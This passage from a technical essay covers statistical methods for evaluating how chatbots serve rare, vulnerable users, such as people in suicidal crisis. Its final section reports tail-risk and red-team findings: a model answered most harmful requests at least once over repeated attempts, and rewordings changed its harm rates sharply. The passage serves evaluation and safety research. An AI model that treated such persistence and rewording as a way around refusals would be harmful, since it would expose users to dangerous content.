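Clustering by the user's task may well spread conversations with people in crisis across many clusters, because someone in crisis may be writing a story, asking about medication or complaining about a job. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. When Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's summaries by hand, they found that the main fault was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations, although the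 summaries tended to keep the more harmful ones.

Using more clusters makes each one smaller, so crises could form a cluster of their own, but more findings would be due to chance and more clusters would fall below the privacy minimum. A run on 250,000 conversations would contain about 375 crises. If these split into eight equal clusters, each would hold about 47 conversations, and all eight would be removed under a minimum size of 50, which Annamalai and colleagues give as an example.

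Clustering only the failures is more promising. In the running example, crises account for 23% of Model A's failures and 2.3% of Model B's, compared with 0.15% of all conversations. General descriptions like those in *PARLEY* might also help, because a description such as "the reply ignored a sign of distress" could group a failure in a story with one in a question about medication. But a cluster of failures doesn't give a failure rate. A hundred failures about recipes may only mean that many people ask about recipes. To calculate the rate, the evaluator still has to find the successful conversations of the same kind, as with SemSlicer.

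A search can find much smaller groups when it names what to look for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used the same system to look for specific kinds of election-related requests in 250,000 conversations. It reports that requests that broke the company's election rules appeared in about 0.002% of US conversations, which is at most five in the sample. A cluster that small would not appear in a published set of results.

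### When the search finds nothing

An empty search is weak evidence that no group is badly served. In Domino's tests, every setting contained a failing slice, and the method missed 64% of them. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has such a slice, and that a search would find it 36% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an empty search, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5) ≈ 39%.

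If the search would find a group of 0.15% only 5% of the time, the probability falls only from 50% to 49%.

These detection rates come from other data or from guesswork, but an evaluator can measure one by adding conversations from a known group to a copy of the log and checking whether the search finds them. Suppose it finds 150 planted crisis conversations among 100,000 conversations in 18 of 20 attempts. If the same search finds nothing in the real log, the probability that the log contains such a group falls from 50% to about 9%. This estimate applies only to groups of that size whose conversations and failure rate resemble the planted ones. If the users in the planted conversations mention suicide openly, the test gives little evidence about whether the search would find users who hide suicidal thoughts.

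## Guessing group membership with a classifier

If we know which group to look for, we can use a group classifier, a model that guesses from the log whether each conversation belongs to the group. We then measure how often the chatbot fails in the conversations the classifier flags. Auditors have long done something similar with race. US lenders aren't allowed to collect an applicant's race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, so auditors guess it from surnames and addresses using census data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, describe how a US regulator used these guesses to support a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over its car loans. They also prove that such guesses generally can't establish how differently a lender treats two groups.

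People in crisis are a harder case, because they are far rarer and some of them hide it.

### When half the alarms are false

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of group members that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-members that it leaves unflagged. Take an example classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. Of the 1,500 crisis conversations in the running example, it flags 1,200 and misses 300. It also flags about 1,000 of the 998,500 other conversations. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are crises, is therefore

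1,200 / (1,200 + 1,000) ≈ 55%.

With a specificity of 99%, which still sounds excellent, there would be about 10,000 false alarms and the precision would be only 11%.

OpenAI describes this trade-off in a footnote to its October 2025 crisis figures, saying it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania, and at that rate only about 7% of the example classifier's flags would be right. The post doesn't give the precision or sensitivity of OpenAI's own system.

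False alarms dilute the measured risk, as with the earlier automatic flag. The figures below assume that, within each group, the classifier is as likely to flag a failure as a success.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True risk in crisis conversations | 20% | 2% |
| Failure rate among flagged conversations, specificity 99.9% | 11.0% | 1.2% |
| Failure rate among flagged conversations, specificity 99% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

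The ranking is right in every row, but with the looser classifier Model A would pass a 5% limit.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, guessed the race of defendants in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, from their names, using classifiers that were right about 69% of the time. Measured with these guesses, a racial gap in the models' predictions was 2 percentage points, when the true gap was more than 10. Even the ranking of models was wrong, with random forests looking fairer than decision trees when the opposite was true.

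Zhu and colleagues proved a limit on this error for two groups, under the same assumption as in the table. The measured gap can be off by at most the true gap multiplied by the sum of two error rates, which are the share of flagged cases that don't belong to the group and the share of unflagged cases that do. For Model A, this is

19.9 points × (45% + 0.03%) ≈ 9 points.

For Model B it is less than 1 point, so using the raw figures favours the worse model most. Zhu and colleagues advise trusting such figures only when the classifier is good and the true gap is small. Someone looking for a badly served group usually suspects a large gap, so in practice this advice means not trusting the figures.

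### Correcting for known error rates

If we know the sensitivity and specificity, we can undo the dilution. The flagged share of the log is

flagged share = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π),

and solving for the group's true share gives

π = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. The example classifier flags 0.22% of conversations, and the formula correctly turns this into 0.15%.

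The formula also works on the failures alone if both of the classifier's error rates are the same among failures as among successes. The classifier flags 241 of Model A's 1,299 failures, or 18.6%. After correction, crises make up 23.1% of the failures, or 300. Dividing 300 by the 1,500 crises gives the correct risk of 20%.

We also need to know the specificity very precisely. Suppose we test the classifier on 10,000 conversations known not to be crises, and it flags ten. The true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 99.82% to 99.95%. Model A's corrected crisis risk would be 60% at the lower figure and 14% at the higher one.

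It is safer to have someone read the 2,200 flagged conversations. If they recognise every real crisis, they would find 1,200, including 240 failures, so the risk among detected crises is 20% whatever the classifier's specificity. This estimate excludes the 300 crises that the classifier missed.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, used a small language model to search 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force for signs of mental ill health and three other vulnerabilities. The model labelled each passage five times, and the researchers then reviewed 250 passages to estimate its error rates and statistically correct its results. The correction lowered the estimated share of incidents with any sign of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%. For homelessness, the share fell from 9.7% to 2.9%, because the model had counted people merely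 for being in a hotel or hospital or being reported missing.

The 95% interval for mental ill health ran from 19.4% to 26.7%. That is precise enough for a group that appears in about a fifth of incidents, but an uncertainty of several points would be many times the size of a group that makes up 0.15%. Relins and Birks also found that errors on individual incidents remained frequent and unpredictable, so we can't use the corrected total to identify which incidents involved a vulnerable person.

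### Weighting by probability

Many classifiers give a probability of membership as well as a yes or no. We can then use every conversation and weight it by that probability. If conversation i has probability pᵢ and loss Lᵢ, the estimate is

group risk ≈ Σ pᵢLᵢ / Σ pᵢ.

*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work in which this estimator improved on simple flagging, provided that the probabilities were calibrated. Even with calibrated probabilities, the estimate is biased unless group membership is unrelated to failure among conversations with the same recorded features. Kallus and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic for most proxies.

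Suppose every flagged conversation in the running example gets a 55% probability of being a crisis and every unflagged one gets 0.03%, which is perfectly calibrated. The weighted estimate for Model A is then only 8.8%, less than half the true risk, because nearly all the flagged failures are crises but the formula counts each as only 55% of one. In the COMPAS tests by Zhu and colleagues, weighting did worse than simple flagging. Its error in one measure of the racial gap was 58 to 67% of the true value, compared with 41 to 51% for flagging.

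Weighting by membership probability has done better in training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) used these probabilities in place of group labels to train a classifier of hair colour in photographs of faces. With group labels for 988 photographs, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 89.4%. The version of group distributionally robust optimisation that needs a group label for every photograph used more than 180,000 labels and reached 88.7%. But both accuracies were calculated using true group labels for the test photographs.

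### Estimating shares without classifying anyone

Quantification estimates what share of a set belongs to a group, without deciding which members do. Fabris and colleagues split the cases by the model's output and estimate the group's share in each part. For a chatbot, the parts could be failures and successes. In the running example, a good quantifier would estimate that crises make up 23% of Model A's failures and 0.12% of its successes. Those shares equal 300 failed and 1,200 successful crisis conversations, which gives the correct risk of 300/1,500 = 20%.

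Because this method makes a separate estimate for the failures, it avoids the assumption that spoils the weighted estimate. It requires labelled examples of both failures and successes, and the group's members must look much the same in those examples as in the log. The group's share may differ between the two, which is useful when the labelled data contain far more crises than real traffic. The Rogan–Gladen correction is one of the simplest quantification methods.

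Fabris and colleagues found that quantification beat both flagging and weighting in five kinds of test, including tests where the population had changed since labelling. Two of the methods also gave accurate totals even though they were poor at identifying individuals. That is attractive for evaluating how a model serves users in crisis, because a list of probably suicidal users would itself be dangerous. But the tests concerned demographic groups, and the results may not carry over to a group that makes up only 0.15% of users.

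Zhu and colleagues' method needs no labelled examples. It uses three classifiers whose errors are independent and estimates their error rates from how often they agree. On COMPAS, this reduced the error in estimating the same racial gap to between 11 and 31% of the gap's true value. But three classifiers that read the same conversation are unlikely to err independently. If a user never mentions their distress, all three will probably miss it and agree, just as they would about someone who isn't in crisis.

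### When the classifier and the chatbot miss the same people

The corrected estimate for Model A was right only because the model failed equally often in detected and undetected crises. We have good reason to doubt that this is usually true, because the classifier and the chatbot depend on the same text, and a hint too subtle for one is often too subtle for the other. When the chatbot misses the hint, it treats the user like anyone else, which may be the wrong thing to do.

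Suppose that Model A's 300 crisis failures fall mostly among the users whom the classifier misses:

| | Conversations | Failures | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected crises | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Undetected crises | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| All crises | 1,500 | 300 | 20% |

Of the cases the classifier flags as crises, 121 are failures, of which 120 are real crises and one is a false alarm. The Rogan–Gladen correction removes the false alarm and divides by roughly 0.8 to allow for missed crises, which gives 150 crisis failures and a risk of 10%. The true risk is 20%. The correction adds the right number of missed crises but assumes they failed at the same rate as the detected ones.

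Product design can make this worse. Since 2025, OpenAI has routed some sensitive conversations to safer models. If an evaluator's classifier picks up the same signs as the routing system, the users it detects will mostly have talked to the safer model, and the users it misses will mostly have talked to the ordinary one.

The bias could also go the other way. People who openly ask for methods of suicide may be harder for a chatbot to handle well than people who only hint at how they feel. In that case the corrected estimate would be too high. We can't tell from the detected crises alone which way the bias goes.

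### Bounds without the assumption

Kallus and colleagues show how much we can conclude without assuming anything about the missed cases. They consider one dataset with outcomes and proxies, such as surnames, but no group membership, and another with proxies and group membership but no outcomes. Unless the proxies perfectly predict either membership or the outcome, more than one value of the gap between the groups is consistent with the data, however large the datasets are.

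The sharp bounds come from applying the method of bounds separately for each value of the proxy. If n conversations have a given value, of which m are crises and f are failures, the number of crisis failures lies between

max(0, f + m − n) and min(f, m).

The proxy here is the flag. The flagged conversations include 1,200 crises and 121 failures, so between 0 and 121 of those crises could have failed. The unflagged ones include 300 crises and about 1,178 failures, so between 0 and 300 of those crises could have failed. Model A's crisis risk is between 0 and 421/1,500, or 28%. This range is much narrower than the 0 to 87% derived from the average, and it contains both the true 20% and the mistaken estimate of 10%.

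Better proxies give narrower ranges. In their case studies, Kallus and colleagues got narrow ranges when they used genetic information as a proxy for race, and wide ones when they used location or income. For the chatbot, reading the flagged conversations would show that 120 of the flagged failures are real crises, which would raise the lower end of the range to 8%.

Once we know how the detected crises went, the bound is simple. If the classifier detects a share s of crises, and the risk is d among detected crises and u among undetected ones, then

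crisis risk = s × d + (1 − s) × u.

We know nothing about u except that it can't exceed 1, so

crisis risk ≤ s × d + (1 − s).

Suppose a much better model fails in at most 1% of detected crises. With 20% of crises undetected, we can certify only that its crisis risk is no higher than

0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8%.

Even a model that never failed on detected crises could not get below 20%. To certify this model at the 5% limit, we would need a classifier that detects 96% of crises.

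Alternatively, we can state an assumption about the undetected crises and let readers judge it. To certify a risk of 5% with this classifier, we would have to assume the model fails in no more than 21% of undetected crises, which is 21 times its rate among detected ones. In the table above, Model A failed six times as often in undetected crises as in detected ones. I would fairly readily accept the 21% assumption for an otherwise good model, but a reader who didn't could use another figure.

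These bounds also treat the sensitivity as known, but the measured value is probably too high. We normally measure sensitivity on conversations that people have labelled by reading them, and those people will miss users who show no sign of crisis. Suppose readers recognise only three quarters of crises, and the classifier finds 80% of those and none of the rest. Its true sensitivity is then 60%, and the limit rises from 20.8% to 40.6%.

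In the police study, control-room staff had marked 358 incidents as involving mental ill health, but the language model found no sign of it in the logs for 121 of them. Relins and Birks suggest that staff may have known something from earlier incidents or other systems. But staff also applied the marks inconsistently, and many of the unexplained ones were on prank calls and traffic incidents, so we can't treat the marks as the truth either.

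### A grader who doesn't know the user

The people or models that grade replies can miss the same cases. If nothing in the conversation suggests a crisis, a grader may pass a reply that harmed that particular user, and the failure won't appear in the data.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a grader's knowledge of the user matters when grading advice on health and personal finance. They prepared 48 questions that anyone might ask, based on Reddit posts, and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in healthcare and financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as heavy debt, isolation and chronic illness.

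OpenAI's model o3 then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a particular client. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For clients with medium vulnerability, it fell by about one point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For clients with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

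Real users may tell a chatbot about themselves, which could let it adapt its answer. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the client to each question. In one version, professionals ranked which facts mattered most for safe advice. In the other, 100 regular users of language models per theme ranked which facts they would be most likely to mention. The two rankings largely agreed, and the choice between them made no significant difference.

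The extra facts helped highly vulnerable clients most, raising the score of the answers they received from 3 to almost 4. But a judge who knew the client's full circumstances still scored the answers about one point lower than a judge who didn't, so the problem would shrink but not disappear if users disclosed more. The rankings are also based on what people say they would disclose, and they may disclose less in a crisis.

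The study's main weakness is that Kempermann and colleagues did not check o3's scores against expert ratings. o3 might give almost any answer a lower score when the prompt includes a client's debts and illness, so we can't tell how much of the two-point drop reflects real danger. The pattern was similar for all three chatbots and both topics, but o3 produced every score, so this doesn't rule out bias in the scoring. The study also used single messages about health and money, not conversations with people in crisis.

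Still, the direction of the effect is plausible, and it affects the calculations above. The 20.8% limit already assumes that the model fails in every undetected crisis, so overlooked failures there can't raise it. But the 1% failure rate among detected crises could be too low. If the grader overlooked half of those failures, the true rate would be 2% and the limit would be 21.6%.

### Signals from earlier conversations

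Sometimes the missing circumstances are in the same user's earlier conversations. OpenAI's safety summaries, temporary notes introduced in May 2026, carry some of that information forward. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance, and OpenAI says they are not a general memory of the user.

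In OpenAI's tests of risk that emerged across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Within single long conversations, the company's wider changes to context recognition improved them by 50% and 16% respectively. These test cases were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI doesn't give the failure rates before and after. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they contain some mistakes. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

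An evaluator with access to the summaries could give them to the classifier and the grader, which should help both. But a summary exists only if a model noticed an earlier sign, so summaries can't help with users who have never shown one. They can therefore widen the gap in risk between detected and undetected crises. Suppose summaries halve Model A's risk in detected crises, from 10% to 5%, and leave it at 60% in undetected ones. The true crisis risk falls from 20% to 16%, while the Rogan–Gladen estimate falls from 10% to 5%. The estimate overstates the improvement and would put Model A right at the 5% limit.

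### What the law allows and requires

A classifier that guesses who is suicidal creates sensitive data about people who may never have agreed to it. In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include health data, according to the annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. A flag on a conversation that marks an identifiable user as possibly suicidal very probably counts as health data.

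The EU's AI Act originally gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with Article 4a. The new article covers providers and deployers of all AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to affect people's health and safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the European Commission had wanted to require only that the processing be necessary, but legislators kept the test of "strict necessity".

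A far higher failure rate for people in crisis seems to fit this description, although the example in the Regulation's preamble concerns tools that assess applications for permits and licences. Several of the conditions in Article 4a would directly affect an evaluation:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job effectively. A company would therefore have to explain why tests with simulated users were not enough.
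- Other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data, which seems to rule out handing the flags to an outside evaluator.
- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A later auditor may therefore be unable to repeat the measurement.

Article 4a permits this work but doesn't require anyone to do it.

In the United States, several states now require chatbot operators to respond to signs of crisis. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish details of the protocol,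 and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must contain the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and a description of the operator's protocols, but no personal information about users. Operators must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, points out that the law gives no guidance on what these are.

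The number of referrals is a poor measure of how well a chatbot serves people in crisis. If every flag from the example classifier triggered a referral, it would produce about 2,200 referrals per million conversations. With a specificity of 99%, it would produce about 11,200 and still find the same 1,200 crises. A rise in referrals could mean more crises, better detection or more false alarms. An earlier draft of the bill, which LegiPlex compares with later versions, would have required operators to count detected cases of suicidal ideation and undergo regular third-party audits. The enacted law includes neither requirement. Counting detections would have had much the same problem, but auditors could at least have asked how many crises the operator missed.

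Other states are following. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Crisis protocols are common, but the laws differ in which products they cover and what operators must do. The newest ones focus on children. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California approved limits on chatbot sessions in September 2026, and *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026) describes wider restrictions in New York the following month.

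California requires an operator to refer a user when the user "expresses" suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. An operator could therefore follow its protocol every time and still fail users who have such thoughts but don't express them.

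## Deciding how many conversations to review

The bounds for undetected crises assume that the failure rate among detected crises is known. Someone has to read conversations to establish that rate, and the evaluator should work out how many before the reading starts.

### The zero-failure rule

If a model fails in a share p of a group's conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen ones contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, we need a test that a model at exactly 1% would pass no more than 5% of the time:

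0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

We therefore need 299 conversations without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended a shortcut to surgeons called the rule of three. After n cases without a complication, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/n.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to published safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its true rate of harmful answers could still be 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would pass the same test with no harmful answers 59% of the time.

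The 299 conversations must all come from the group. If crises make up 0.15% of traffic, we have to read about

299 / 0.0015 ≈ 199,000

random conversations to find them. At five minutes each, that is more than eight years of full-time work for one person. It is also only an average, and to be 95% sure of finding 299 crises we should plan for about 219,000.

### What a classifier saves

The example classifier greatly reduces the number of conversations that need review to find most of the crises. It flags about 2,200 conversations in a million, including 1,200 of the 1,500 crises. The other 300 are among the roughly 997,800 unflagged conversations, a rate of one in 3,326.

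| Conversations read | Share that are crises | Reviews needed to find 299 crises |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from the whole log | 0.15% | 299 / 0.0015 ≈ 199,000 |
| Flagged only | 55% | 299 / 0.546 ≈ 550 |
| Unflagged only | 0.03% | 299 × 3,326 ≈ 994,000 |

So 550 reviews are enough for the detected crises, and the same assurance about the undetected ones takes about a million.

We may not need the same assurance for both. Suppose we only want to show that the risk over all crises is below 5%. Without the classifier, that takes 59 crises without a failure, or about 39,000 random conversations. With the classifier, the case that is hardest to rule out is a model that never fails in detected crises but fails in 25% of undetected ones, which would put the overall risk at exactly 5%. Eleven undetected crises without a failure rule this out, because 0.75¹¹ is about 4%. But finding eleven takes

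11 × 3,326 ≈ 37,000

unflagged conversations, plus about 110 flagged ones to get 59 detected crises. The classifier has saved us about 7% of the reading.

A better classifier hardly reduces the number of conversations we need to review. If it missed half as many crises, we would need to find about half as many undetected crises, but we would have to review twice as many conversations to find each one. Most of the review becomes unnecessary only when the classifier misses fewer than 5% of crises, because the model could then fail in every missed crisis without the overall risk exceeding the limit.

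This calculation also assumes that we know the classifier's sensitivity. Anglin (2026) calculates in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points requires about 245 true members of the group. Finding them would mean reading about 163,000 randomly chosen conversations, four times as many as the 5% certificate itself requires. Reading would still miss users in crisis who show no sign of it.

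### Leaving room for some failures

A test that allows no failures requires the fewest conversations, but good models often don't pass it. Model B fails in 2% of crisis conversations, well under the 5% limit, yet it has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 of them without a failure. We can allow some failures if we read more conversations. The table uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the exact upper limit for a proportion.

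| Failures allowed | Crises needed | Random conversations to read | Chance that Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 39,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 62,000 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 83,000 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 121,000 | 70% |
| 6 | 234 | 156,000 | 81% |

The evaluator must choose a row before reading any conversations. Starting with the first row and moving down after each failure would give a bad model several chances to pass. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies automated control policies, also notes that the required sample size grows rapidly as the true failure rate approaches the limit. No number of conversations would justify a 1% certificate for Model B.

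### Reading some conversations more often than others

An evaluator who wants an estimate as well as a pass or fail can divide the log into strata by classifier score, read a random sample from each, and weight the results by stratum size. The estimate is valid even with a poor classifier, as long as the sampling within each stratum is random and no stratum is skipped.

Suppose we read 1,000 of the 2,200 flagged conversations and 10,000 of the unflagged ones. Each flagged conversation we read then represents about two, and each unflagged one about 100. We would expect three crises among the 10,000. If the model failed in one of them, that would add about 100 crisis failures to the estimate, raising the estimated risk for a group of 1,500 by nearly 7 percentage points. So although the estimate is right on average, a single conversation can push it past the limit.

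Importance weighting takes the same idea further by giving every conversation its own chance of selection and dividing each result by that chance. We have to record those chances, and no conversation that might be a failure can have a chance of zero. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined weighting with strata to monitor classifiers with few errors. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave a mean squared error about one-ninth of that from 100 random labels. Gains elsewhere were mostly smaller. On a breast-cancer dataset, importance weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores predicted the errors poorly, and adding strata corrected this.

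Assigning fewer readers to the strata where the scores look most certain can make an estimate less accurate. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) estimated how often the answers of 19 question-answering systems were supported by the evidence cited. For one system, the automatic scores in the top stratum were close to 1, so the allocation rule cut that stratum from 25 human labels to five. But people judged only 77% of those answers to be supported, and the mean squared error was 72% higher than when each stratum was sampled in proportion to its size. For another system, the same rule halved the error. Proportional sampling seems the better default for estimating an overall average, but for crises it would send nearly every reader to unflagged conversations. A sensible compromise is to read many flagged conversations and a substantial random sample of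 the rest.

### Combining automatic and human grades

A language model can grade every conversation cheaply, but its grades are a poor substitute for human ones. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people about which of two chatbot answers was better in only 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that automatic grades alone give a biased estimate, while a small set of human grades alone gives a noisy one.

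Prediction-powered inference uses both. We take the mean automatic grade over all the conversations, then add the mean difference between human and automatic grades in a random sample:

estimate = mean automatic grade + mean (human grade − automatic grade).

Suppose an automatic grader fails 6.4% of 20,000 flagged conversations with Model A. Clinicians read a random 500 and fail 55 of them. The automatic grader failed 33 of the same 500, including 27 that the clinicians failed. The clinicians' failure rate is therefore higher by (55 − 33)/500, or 4.4 percentage points, and adding this to 6.4% gives an estimated failure rate of 10.8%. The margin of error is about 2.3 points, compared with 2.7 for the clinicians' grades alone. Matching that precision without the automatic grader would take about 720 clinician grades, or about 220 more.

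That reduction is useful, but much smaller than one might hope for from 20,000 automatic grades. Its size depends mainly on how often the human and automatic grades disagree. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, cite a proof by Dorner and colleagues that the correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half when the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades. Stratifying by the automatic grade may already provide most of the benefit. After Liu, Zou and colleagues sorted answers into ten strata by score, the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5%.

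The conversations that people review must be representative of those the machine graded. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on the results so far. If clinicians read whatever looked alarming, we would need to know each conversation's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly.

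### When the graders are wrong

So far we have treated the human grades as correct, although even clinicians often disagree. Grading errors in either direction make the zero-failure rule unreliable. If a reader wrongly fails 1% of good replies, a perfect model has only a 5% chance of passing all 299 conversations. Rereading the failures corrects this, but missed failures are harder to correct. If readers overlook a fifth of the bad replies, a true failure rate of 1% appears as 0.8%, and we need 373 conversations instead of 299. So someone also has to reread a sample of the passes.

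Readers can also be wrong about who is in crisis. If a reader mistook one in a thousand ordinary unflagged conversations for a crisis, only about 70 of 299 apparent crises among the unflagged conversations would be real, and including the rest would lower the measured risk.

For automatic graders, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adjust the limit itself. Suppose the grader catches 80% of bad replies and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. A model exactly at the 5% limit would then appear to fail in

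5% + (80% − 5%) × 5% = 8.75%

of conversations. The model has to come in below that figure, by a margin that allows for uncertainty in the grader's error rates.

That margin can be large. If we estimated the error rates from 100 good replies and 10 bad ones, the threshold with 20,000 automatic grades would fall from 8.75% to about 5.2%. A model that never failed would still appear to fail 5% of the time, so it would barely pass. With 1,000 good replies and 100 bad ones, the threshold would rise to 7.6%, and Model B, which would appear to fail 6.5% of the time, would usually pass. The grader's error rates also have to be the same in the new conversations as in the calibration set.

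Feng and colleagues found in experiments that prediction-powered inference usually needed less data than this method, although this method has the advantage of showing how good the grader is. They warn that their approximations may not hold when failures are rare, and they leave disagreement among human graders to future work. Both problems are serious for crisis conversations.

### Several conversations from one user

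All the sums above treat conversations as independent. But a model that misreads one user's way of hinting at distress will probably misread it again the next night, so ten conversations with one person tell us less than ten conversations with ten people. The usual correction is the design effect,

1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the average number of conversations per user and ρ is the share of the variation in failures that comes from differences between users. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

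With ρ = 0.1 and three conversations per user, 299 conversations are worth about 249 independent ones. With 30 per user, they are worth about 77, and finding no failures would show only that the failure rate is below 3.8%. Anglin tested such corrections by simulation. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, one type of 95% interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time when adjusted for the effective sample size, and 94.7% when also adjusted for the small number of people.

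An evaluator who finds no failures can't estimate ρ from the sample, because every result is the same. They can borrow a value from earlier data, or avoid needing one by reading only one conversation per user. Reading one per user gives each user equal weight, so it measures an average across users. To estimate the risk per conversation, they have to weight each result by how many crisis conversations that user had, which they may not know.

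### Stopping early

Reviewers want to stop as soon as the answer is clear, but checking an ordinary confidence interval after every batch and stopping when it looks good makes a false finding more likely, because each check is another chance for error. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranking 200 times. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly reported differences between the models in 30 to 51% of runs, while a test designed for continuous checking did so in 1.6%.

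One remedy is to decide in advance how many times to check the results and to use a stricter cut-off at each check. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) did this with 206 vision-language models in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*. They stopped once the score was known to within 2.5 points, which cut the evaluation cost by 80%.

Testing by betting lets the evaluator check the results any number of times. For the 5% limit, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.98/0.95 ≈ 1.03 after each good crisis conversation and by 0.02/0.05 = 0.4 after each failure. The evaluator certifies the model if the score ever reaches 20. If the true risk is 5% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, by Ville's inequality.

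A model with no failures passes after 97 crises, compared with 59 in the fixed test, and each failure adds about 30 to that number. Model B would need about 250 on average. The simpler bound in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) is also valid at every sample size, but it would take about 1,200 crises with no failures to get below 5%.

Zhou and colleagues combine betting with automatic grades and choose which items people should label next. The standard allocation, which minimises the variance of the estimate, rarely selects items that the automatic grader is confident about. Such an item carries a large weight when it is selected, so it could wipe out the score if the grader is wrong about it. The evaluator can therefore make only small bets. In their tests, the standard allocation needed more labels as the grader's accuracy rose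 from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their design gives each item a minimum chance of review, in proportion to how far the result could fall below the grader's prediction. This protects against items such as a crisis that both the classifier and the grader missed.

### Rare outputs and rare users

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* presents a way to estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt, even when such answers are very rare. The method samples from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the copy. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

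Such small chances add up over repeated attempts. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Harmless-looking rewordings of a request changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The method relies on an automatic grader and requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators of commercial chatbots don't have.

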